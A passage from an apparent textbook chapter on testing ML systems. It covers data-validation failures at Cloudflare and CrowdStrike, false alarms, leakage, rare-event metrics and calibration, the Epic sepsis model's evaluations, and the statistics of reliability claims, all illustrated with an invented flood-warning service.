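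Cloudflare carries internet traffic for other companies' websites. One of its products uses a machine learning model to estimate whether a person or a program sent each request. The model depends on a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses. Software rebuilt this file from a database every five minutes and sent it to every machine in the network.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see some underlying tables that they could already reach indirectly. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns using the table's name, without specifying a database. After the change, it also returned the columns of the underlying tables, which filled the file with duplicate rows. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the model normally used about 60 features and that the software had room for 200. The new file had more than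 200.

Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, the software that handles each request. The new version crashed on the oversized file, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Cloudflare's *Bot scores* explains that scores run from 1 (almost certainly a program) to 99 (almost certainly a person), and that 0 means the software did not compute one. A rule that blocks every score below 30 also blocks 0, so customers with such a rule would have turned away many real visitors.

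The network recovered and then failed again, which made the fault hard to diagnose. Engineers were updating the database one part at a time, so each rebuild produced a good or a bad file depending on which part ran the query. The company's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, happened to go down too, and the engineers suspected an attack. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had a good one in place by 14:30, about three hours after visitors to customers' sites first saw errors. All services were back to normal at 17:06.

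Either a check for duplicate feature names or a comparison with the previous file's size would have caught the bad file before it left the database. The limit of 200 did catch it, but the new proxy had no safe response when a file exceeded the limit. The zero in the old proxy was a different mistake, because it made a missing score look like a very low one. The flood service would make the same mistake if it stored a missing water level as 0. Cloudflare has since promised to check files that its own systems generate as strictly as it checks input from users.

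### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

A validator can also contain the same error as the data it checks. CrowdStrike sells security software that watches Windows computers for signs of attack, and it often sends them new content files listing patterns to look for. In February 2024 it introduced a new type of pattern. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of this type had 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied values for only 20.

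The company had a validator for content files, but it checked them against the definition, so it too expected 21 values. The automated tests also missed the mismatch, because all 12 test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so the program never needed to look at the missing one. The first few files that customers received also had a wildcard there. On 19 July a new file specified a particular value in the 21st field. The program tried to read past the end of its list of 20, and the computers crashed.

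The fault was in a content file and the code that read it, not in an AI model. CrowdStrike describes these files as configuration data, separate from its AI. The case is still relevant to AI-enabled systems because they depend on the same kinds of files and validators.

CrowdStrike's fixes included counting the fields when it builds the software, checking the length of the list before reading from it, and testing every field with something other than a wildcard. In the invented flood service, a set of test readings that all had the status "measured" would be equivalent to the wildcard. The code for "estimated" readings would never run, so the tests would pass even if that code was broken. The validator's mistake would be repeated if a contractor and a programmer both worked from the same wrong document. To guard against that, testers need to compare the schema with what the gauges actually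 send and what the model's code actually expects.

### False alarms from strict checks

Making every check stricter in response to these failures would produce more false alarms. If one check in the flood service wrongly flagged one reading in 1,000, it would raise about 12 false alarms a day. Eight such checks would raise about 92, and the forecasters would soon stop looking at the alarms.

Automatically generated checks seem especially prone to this. Chen and colleagues tested two widely used tools on 63 datasets that should have passed and 63 that should have failed. Amazon's Deequ raised 19 false alarms and missed 36 of the bad datasets. Google's TensorFlow Data Validation raised 31 false alarms and missed 31 bad datasets, so it was right about half the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both tools. Engineers normally edit the suggested checks, and Chen and colleagues built the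 test around assumptions hidden in the code that uses the data, which neither tool reads. Their own system has a language model read that code first. With GPT-5, it raised only 2 false alarms and missed 15 bad datasets. When they asked GPT-5 to write the checks in one step, it missed only 6 but raised 33 false alarms.

In their travel company example, the checks quarantine a batch of bookings because it contains the unfamiliar country code "GER" and a rare category of guest. Both are valid, so the engineers release the batch. A training program then crashes because it divides revenue by its standard deviation, which is zero that night, a problem the checks had missed.

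Drift alarms have a similar problem when batches are small. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing had changed. The commonly used population stability index adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share) over all the groups of values, and engineers often set the alarm at 0.2. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200 records a day. Chance explains much of this, because with ten groups and 50 records, random variation alone produces an average index of about 9/50, or 0.18, for each field.

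In the flood service, the rise in estimated readings from 2% to 14% gives an index of about 0.25, enough for an alarm. Across the network, which sends thousands of readings a day, that would be good evidence of a real change. A single gauge sends only 96 a day, so a daily alarm on one gauge would be much weaker evidence. Pooling three days would give 288 readings, but successive readings of a river tend to be similar, so they provide less information than 288 independent readings would.

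A detector that raises few false alarms may also miss real changes. One of the five that Singh tested raised almost no false alarms but detected almost none of the changes he introduced. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, did best. It raised under one false alarm in 30 days and detected a change on up to 90% of the days with the largest change. Singh's conclusion that stricter thresholds greatly reduce false alarms is doubtful, because his detailed counts are identical with and without them.

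Better validation methods can raise precision, the share of alarms that point to a real problem. In a case study at a large technology company, the method presented in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) averaged 2.1 times the precision of an earlier method. For a new service, the most direct way to test the checks is to run them on old records before launch. Records from an ordinary month show how many false alarms to expect, and a month of records with planted faults shows how many faults the checks catch.

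### When to block, repair or quarantine data

After a check fails, the software can block the data, repair them, or quarantine them, which means setting them aside for a person to examine while the service carries on without them. The planners should decide which before launch, because a forecaster in a storm won't have time to. For the invented service, some of the rules might be:

| What the check finds | Action | Reason |
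|---|---|---|
| A reading has no time | Block it | Nobody can tell when the river was at that level |
| The same reading arrives twice | Repair by deleting one copy | The correct result is certain |
| One gauge jumps 4.56 metres while its neighbours stay level and no rain falls | Quarantine the gauge and tell a forecaster | A fault is likelier than a flood, but a person should confirm it |
| Eleven gauges rise unusually fast together | Use the readings, mark them as suspect and tell a forecaster | It is probably a flood |
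| A new model settings file lists an input twice | Block it and keep the previous file | The previous file still works |

Repairing a reading is safe only when the correct value is certain. If the software divided by 3.28 whenever a gauge appeared to have switched from metres to feet, it would record a disastrous rise to 6.56 metres as a harmless 2.0. Once the contractor confirms the switch, the service can convert that gauge's readings, keeping the originals in case the contractor is wrong.

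Blocking data is also risky in a flood service, because the most alarming readings look the most like errors. U.S. IOOS uses a single flag for data that are "suspect or of high interest", and allows its rate-of-change test to mark river data as suspect but never as failed, since flow can change dramatically in a short time. If the invented service automatically quarantined every gauge whose reading rose too fast, a storm that affected 11 gauges would leave only 109, one fewer than the service requires to operate, and would disable it at the start of a flood. Comparing neighbouring gauges reduces this risk, but a cloudburst over one steep valley might raise the reading at only one gauge, so the rules also take rainfall into account and involve a forecaster.

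Keeping the last good version works for some data but not for others. In a 2026 account of its repairs, Cloudflare says its systems would now refuse a feature file they couldn't read and continue with the old one. If there were no old file, they would let traffic through without the bot check, which the company considers better than an outage. An hour-old feature list is nearly as good as a new one, but an hour-old river level may be dangerously wrong. The flood service should therefore keep its old settings file but never present an old reading as current.

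## Evaluating the model

Once the data have passed their checks, testers can measure how well the model forecasts. The first job is to choose the test data.

### Building an independent test set

It would be a mistake to draw test cases for the invented flood service at random, even though that is the simplest method. One storm can flood several neighbouring districts on the same day, and a random draw would put some of them in the training data and the rest in the test data. The model could then score well by recognising a storm from its training data.

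The service should hold back whole years instead, preferably the latest ones, because in live use the model always forecasts a period later than its training data. Holding back a few whole districts would show how well the model forecasts for a river it was not trained on. Testing it on records from a neighbouring region, with different gauges and different clerks, would show whether it had merely learned one office's recording habits.

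The invented service has only 60 flooded district-days, too few for large versions of all these tests. One compromise is to leave out each year in turn, train the model on the other 19, and test it on the missing year, so that every flood is used once for testing. This is weaker than a test on the latest years, because the model learns from data recorded after the year it forecasts.

Testers also need to know who decided that a flood had happened. If the labels came from the old warning office's log, any flood the office missed would count as an ordinary day, and the test would treat a correct prediction of it as a false alarm. Insurance claims and fire-service records could fill some of the gaps.

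### Auditing for leakage

Leakage occurs when training or testing gives a model information it would not have in live use, which usually makes its score too high. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the effect on 2,047 datasets by running each evaluation correctly and then repeating it with one deliberate mistake. The score was the area under the receiver-operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

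Rescaling the data before splitting them raised the AUROC by 0.005 at most, though textbooks often warn against it. Trying several models on the test data and reporting the best raised it by 0.040 on average. Copies of the same records in the training and test data raised it by more than 0.07 in extreme cases. On the few datasets with genuine dates, ignoring the order of time added 0.023 on average. Most of Roth's datasets had unrelated rows, so the increases could be larger for river data, where each reading closely resembles the last.

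To audit the invented service, testers would check when each input value becomes known. Missing archive values that were filled in from the next reading fail this check. A field recording whether the fire service has put out sandbags is easier to miss. Its value is known before the flood, but only because somebody has already seen the flood coming. The testers would then search for records that appear in both the training and test sets, and count how often anyone has scored a model on the test data.

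A model from an outside supplier is harder to audit, because the supplier may have trained it on public records that include the test years. According to *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), an hourly traffic dataset seems to have been in both the training data and the published test results of TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model. The safest test of such a model uses readings taken after its training ended.

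### Measures for a rare event

Testers count the correct alerts (true positives, TP), false alarms (FP), correct silences (true negatives, TN) and misses (FN), and calculate three measures from them:

- Sensitivity, the share of floods that the model catches, is TP ÷ (TP + FN).
- The false-alarm rate, the share of days without a flood that get an alert, is FP ÷ (FP + TN).
- Precision, the share of alerts that are right, is TP ÷ (TP + FP).

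In the invented service, 40 districts over 20 years give about 292,200 district-days, of which 60 flooded. A model that never warns anyone is right on the other 292,140, so its accuracy, the share of its answers that are right, is 99.98%.

Suppose a more useful model catches 57 of the 60 floods, a sensitivity of 95%, and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. But 1% of 292,140 is about 2,921 false alarms, so only 57 of its roughly 2,978 warnings are right, a precision of 1.9%. Its accuracy is 99.0%, lower than that of the model that never warns.

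Precision is low here because floods are rare. On a test set with equal numbers of flooded and ordinary days, the same model would have a precision of 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.01), or 99%. A vendor who reports precision should therefore also report how common the event was in the test set.

A low overall false-alarm rate can also be misleading, because most days are easy to predict. Suppose the overall rate is 1%, heavy rain fell on 5% of the days without a flood, and every false alarm came on one of those rainy days. Forecasters would then see a false-alarm rate of 20% during storms.

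*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assesses 32 measures. It rejects F1, a popular score that combines sensitivity and precision, because F1 neither rewards correct probabilities nor accounts properly for the consequences of errors. It recommends reporting the AUROC, but only alongside other evidence. The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks cases, so dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though this would stop almost every alert in the flood service.

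### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Suppose the invented model gives a district a probability p of flooding. Staying silent risks a miss, with an average cost of p × (cost of a miss). Sending an alert risks a false alarm, with an average cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). The alert is worth sending when the first cost is at least as large as the second, which happens when

p ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

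If the region decides that a miss is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. A threshold of 40% would imply that a miss was only 1.5 times as harmful, which few residents would accept.

The table shows how the invented model might perform at four thresholds. The last column is the net benefit, which here is the number of floods caught minus one forty-ninth of the number of false alarms.

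| Threshold | Floods caught | Floods missed | False alarms | Precision | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36 | 24 | 24 | 60% | 35.5 |
| 10% | 48 | 12 | 72 | 40% | 46.5 |
| 2% | 54 | 6 | 216 | 20% | 49.6 |
| 0.05% | 57 | 3 | 2,921 | 1.9% | −2.6 |

Lowering the threshold from 10% to 2% catches six more floods, with 24 additional false alarms for each one. Lowering it again to 0.05% catches three more, with about 900 additional false alarms for each. At that setting the net benefit is negative, so by the region's own valuation, sending no alerts would be better.

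People disagree about how to weigh these harms. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that helps surgeons choose an operation for ovarian tumours. Its usual threshold of 10% allows up to nine unnecessary major operations for each one that a patient needs, but clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. Testers should therefore report the net benefit for a range of weightings. Each false alarm may also do more harm when there are many, because residents stop paying attention.

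### Checking calibration

The threshold formula works only if the model's probabilities are right. A model is well calibrated if, among all the days to which it gives a 30% chance of flooding, about 30% flood. To check this, testers sort the forecasts into groups of similar probability and compare the average forecast in each group with the share of days that flooded. The expected calibration error averages the gaps:

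ECE = Σ (n_g ÷ N) × |o_g − f_g|

Here n_g is the number of forecasts in group g, N is the total number of forecasts, o_g is the share of cases in the group that flooded, and f_g is the group's average forecast.

This average is nearly useless for rare events. A model that gave every district a zero chance of flooding every day would have an error of only 0.0002, because floods happen on only 0.02% of district-days. Testers of the invented service should look at the groups with high forecasts, even though few days fall into them. They can also quickly check precision. If the service alerts only when the forecast chance is 40% or above, at least 40% of its alerts should be right, so a precision of 1.9% would mean the model was overstating the danger at least twentyfold.

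### Results by group and condition

Suppose that six of the 60 floods in the invented records happened in small, steep valleys, and that all three floods the model missed were among those six. Its sensitivity would be 95% overall but 50% in the valleys. Six floods are too few for a precise estimate, but the developers would have reason to investigate how the model performs in valleys.

A single alert threshold can produce very different error rates across groups. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The model detected 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and 67% in patients over 69, with false-alarm rates of under 1% and 32%, respectively. Yet its AUROC was higher for the younger group, at 0.87 against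 0.75. Because the model ranked younger patients well by risk, a lower threshold might detect many more sepsis cases among them, although the study included only 54 such cases.

Easy cases can raise a model's overall score and hide poor results on hard ones. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.89 over 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals, but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Dry days would raise the flood model's score in the same way.

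### Shifted and corrupted inputs

Next, testers deliberately change the inputs and rerun the same test cases at the same threshold. The invented service may operate with as few as 110 gauges, so its testers would remove ten at random, then repeat the test without the ten that matter most to the forecasts. They would also delay the readings by 30 minutes and add small errors to the water levels. Testing heavier rain would require a hydrological simulation, because raising the rainfall without raising the rivers would create conditions that never occur.

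The Department of Defense advises testers to find out whether performance declines gradually near the limits or collapses. If the flood model caught 55 floods when gauge readings were off by five centimetres but 30 when they were off by six, the region would need to know how accurate its gauges are. Developers can train a model to do better in the worst cases, but this usually lowers its average performance.

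Testers can corrupt data only in ways they think of, but records from another place also contain differences that nobody planned, as hospitals found with Epic's sepsis model.

### The Epic sepsis model from 2021 to 2026

Epic Systems sells software that many US hospitals use to keep patient records. The first version of its sepsis model, released in 2018, scored each patient's risk from 0 to 100, and Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an external validation using data from their hospital, which had supplied none of the development data. They examined the model's scores for 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, and identified sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

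The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, it raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays. It caught 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709, which gives a sensitivity of 33%, a false-alarm rate of 17% and a precision of 12%. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

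The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the model's lower-than-claimed accuracy to Epic's labels. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each onset from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and clinicians miss some cases.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the findings. The company replied that the threshold was too low for ordinary wards, that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The point about missed patients is fair. The objection to the threshold is weaker, because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms only by missing more cases, and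 the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of the first version and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. A model can perform well at new hospitals, though. When Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke University's Sepsis Watch in the emergency departments of another hospital group, its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96.

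Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found leakage in the usual way of scoring the first version of Epic's sepsis model. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they included only scores from before patients met the definition of sepsis. Also excluding scores from after a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment lowered it to 0.47, no better than guessing. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, and clinicians often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis. Part of the fall came from having less data early in a stay, since a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also dropped, from 0.60 to 0.51.

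Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, with a newer definition of sepsis and the option to retrain it on a hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested retrained copies on 227,091 visits in four health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the second version outperformed the first in all four. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, precision was between 13% and 26%, roughly double that of the first version. The threshold needed to reach 60% ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

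The second version's measured performance also depends on what the evaluators count. Tuttle and colleagues, who tested it without local retraining, first used each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. When they instead judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and precision fell from 14.5% to 4%. Silencing the model for eight hours after each alert reduced the AUROC to 0.53, possibly because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones. The invented flood service faces the same choice, since it makes 96 forecasts per district per day and could count its alerts by forecast, by day or by storm.

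The model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. When Dutta and colleagues ran the second version without showing clinicians its scores, its AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three official definitions. Even a good official definition may put onset at the wrong time. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians about eight real cases, and on average they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the official onset. An alert two hours before the official onset would then arrive five hours after clinicians would have started treatment, but the evaluation would still count it as an early warning.

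### Evaluating the model with its users

None of these scores measures what clinicians do with an alert. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reported that when clinicians could see the alerts from Epic's model, flagged emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients with usual care. A model with a modest score may still help if its alerts prompt clinicians to look at a patient earlier.

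People using a model can also do much worse than the model does alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search. When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and they were no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

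In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

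Tests without real users did not predict these failures. The models did well on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and language models playing the patients got better results than real people did. The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Users' expertise may also matter. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model made the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one.

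In the invented flood service, the users are the two forecasters who confirm each draft. If the model catches 57 of 60 floods and the forecasters approve 90% of the correct drafts, residents get warnings of about 51 floods, and the sensitivity falls from 95% to 85%. At a precision of 1.9%, the forecasters would have to reject about 51 false drafts for every correct one. After a few nights, they might approve fewer than 90% of the correct drafts.

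## Calculating how many tests a claim needs

The hypothetical flood model caught 57 of 60 floods, a sensitivity of 95%. Over another 20 years, with different storms, the same model might catch 54 or 59 of 60. The 95% is therefore an estimate, and its accuracy depends on how many floods the test contained.

### The rule of three

The arithmetic is simplest for a system that passes every test. Suppose it fails on a share p of the cases it will meet in use. Its chance of passing one randomly chosen test is 1 − p, and its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ.

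Testers usually want a system that is worse than claimed to have at most a 5% chance of producing a clean record. They therefore set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean tests, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. A claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 needs 29,956 clean tests by the exact formula, or about 46,000 at 99% confidence.

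"95% confidence" means that a system exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

The calculation assumes that the failure probability stays constant and that the result of one test doesn't affect the next. It also assumes that the test cases resemble the cases in use and that the grader detects every failure. If the grader detects only half of the failures, n tests with no detected failures support an upper limit of 6/n on the failure probability instead of 3/n.

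### What 60 floods can show

When a system fails some of its tests, its estimated sensitivity needs a confidence interval. The invented model caught 57 of 60 floods, which gives a 95% interval of about 86% to 99%, so it might miss as many as one flood in seven or as few as one in 100. A model with a sensitivity at the lower end would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 57 or more of the 60, and one at the upper end would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 57 or fewer. In the steep valleys, where the invented model caught three of six floods, the interval runs from 12% to 88%.

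The false-alarm rate is much more certain because the records contain 292,140 district-days without a flood. If those days were independent, the interval around 1% would run from 0.96% to 1.04%. Collecting more days without a flood would barely improve the estimate of how often the model misses one.

Suppose the region wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. The number of floods it needs depends on how many the model misses during the test:

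| Floods missed | Floods needed in the test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

The model missed three floods, so a test of 60 is far too small. At three flooded district-days a year, the region would need 51 years of records to supply enough floods.

The same arithmetic shows how much a pass criterion can prove. The service's plan requires the model to catch at least 18 of 20 floods. A model that catches only 80% of floods in the long run has a 21% chance of passing, and one that catches 95% has an 8% chance of failing. Planners can calculate both risks before they set the criterion.

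All these figures treat the 60 floods as separate trials. Suppose they came from 12 storms that each flooded five districts. A model that underestimates a storm may miss several of its floods at once, so five floods from one storm provide less evidence than five from different storms. Statisticians adjust for this with

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of floods per storm, and ρ measures how closely results within a storm agree, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (always the same). If ρ is 0.3, the 60 floods provide about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the lower end of the interval for sensitivity drops from 86% to roughly 80%. If ρ is 1, they provide only as much as 12. Even a model that missed none of 12 independent floods could have a miss rate of 22%.

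A simulator can supply more storms. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed by simulating rare conditions more often and then correcting the estimate for the change. The results of both depend on how realistic the simulator is.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Some requirements are too strict to verify with any feasible number of tests. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing over ten hours. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

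The two NASA researchers also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. They applied this to data from an experimental program and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the trend reached the required level, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have three teams write separate programs and use the majority output. If each program fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing can't rule out such correlated failures when the programs are highly reliable. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours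 and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, even though joint failures would be about a thousand times as frequent as independence implies.

One reason programs fail together is that some inputs are harder than others for every program (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). The flood service would have this problem if it kept its old three-metre rule as a backup to the model. A sudden flood in a steep valley is hard for both to catch, and a dead gauge would mislead both. If the model missed 5% of floods and the rule missed 25%, both would therefore probably miss more than the 1.25% that independence implies.

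Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, then sees it run for t hours without a failure, should give it an even chance of running another t hours without one. To give it an even chance of running a billion hours without a failure, that person would first have to see it run for a billion hours without one.

They advise designing the surroundings so that no program needs to be so reliable. They cite draft British nuclear guidance that let nobody assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Supporting that claim takes 29,956 tests without a failure, which is feasible when engineers can automate the testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, while recognising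 how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability this way.

Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. They reject the reading, sometimes given to the 1993 paper, that the limit is a fixed number. Cheaper computers have made long simulated tests possible. With so many tests, Littlewood and Strigini argue, the greater doubt is whether the test equipment and the grader are right.

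### The driving calculation

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the clean-test formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

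That is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, or (1.96 ÷ 0.2)². At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which comes directly from (1 − p)ⁿ.

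Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish before release that cars are safe enough in terms of deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so a few million miles could be enough to test for those. A bigger fleet would shorten the test, since 3,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in about five months. But putting thousands of cars on public roads would already expose the public to the risk that the test was meant to measure.

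### Conservative Bayesian inference

The clean-test formula leaves out everything engineers know about a system apart from its test results. Bayesian methods include that knowledge. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it as results arrive. But few people can justify a probability for every possible rate. When tests produce almost no failures, arbitrary details of the prior can determine the answer.

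*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to road tests. The assessor states a target failure rate, ε, and a confidence, θ, that the car met this target before road testing began. The assessor also sets the lowest failure rate any car could achieve, since a tyre can burst however good the software is. The method assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that failures on different miles are independent.

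Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the claim. If the tests are clean, this worst case gives probability θ to a failure rate of exactly ε. It puts the rest at the claimed limit, p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The confidence after n clean miles is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million. By the same formula, one who starts at 50% needs about 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure.

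The result depends heavily on the prior. With n = 0, the formula returns θ, so the 69 million miles raise confidence only from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who began at 95% would not need to drive at all. An earlier version of the road-test analysis, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), calls the justification of sufficiently strong priors "an unsolved problem".

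One of the researchers argued in December 2025, in a system-safety mailing list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it, but conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove. For example, a car might have a simple, separate system that stops it, which engineers can verify by conventional means. The formula also states the prior explicitly, so a regulator can ask what supports the 90%.

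Suppose the flood service's engineers aimed for a miss rate of 1%, and the region wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. It needs 19 floods without a miss if its prior confidence is 90%, 72 if it is 50%, and 125 if it is 10%. The region can't base its prior on the 60 recorded floods and then count them again as test results. It would need separate evidence, such as the model's record in another region with similar rivers.

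Once failures occur, the conservative method requires far more testing than the ordinary calculation. Zhao and colleagues considered a claim that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers, after a test with 43 deaths. The ordinary calculation requires about 5 billion miles and the conservative one about 79 billion, even with a prior of 90% that the claim is true. Under the worst-case prior for a test with failures, a car that meets the claim is as safe as the floor allows. Such a car would almost never kill 43 people, so the deaths are very strong evidence against the claim.

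### When a clean record is suspicious

A system can also pass a long series of tests because the tests resemble one another. Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a system by its failure probability and by the chance that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, every test gives the same result as the first, so a million tests provide no more evidence than one. A system that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 would then have a probability of just under 0.9999 of passing any number of tests.

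Salako and Zhao then calculated the confidence of an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that results are linked in this way. The assessor's confidence at first rises almost as fast as it would with independent tests, then levels off, and eventually falls towards zero as more clean tests arrive. After a very long clean run, the assessor must seriously consider that the tests may be too easy or that the grader may be missing failures. Confidence falls this far partly because the method always uses the least favourable explanation that the assessor has not excluded. A tester could check the grader by planting known failures and seeing whether it catches them.

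Failures can cluster in live use too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), also by Salako and Zhao, gives the example of a self-driving car that makes several mistakes in a row after driving conditions suddenly change.

The flood service's plan has a similar weakness. It calls for 20 drafts from each of 50 forecasts and requires that none of the 1,000 drafts name a wrong shelter. If the drafts were independent, a clean result would show an error rate below 0.3%. But if certain forecasts always produce the error and the others never do, the test has only 50 independent cases, and a clean result would only show a rate below about 6%. One draft from each of 1,000 forecasts would be better evidence about the error rate.

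### Repeating a test until it passes

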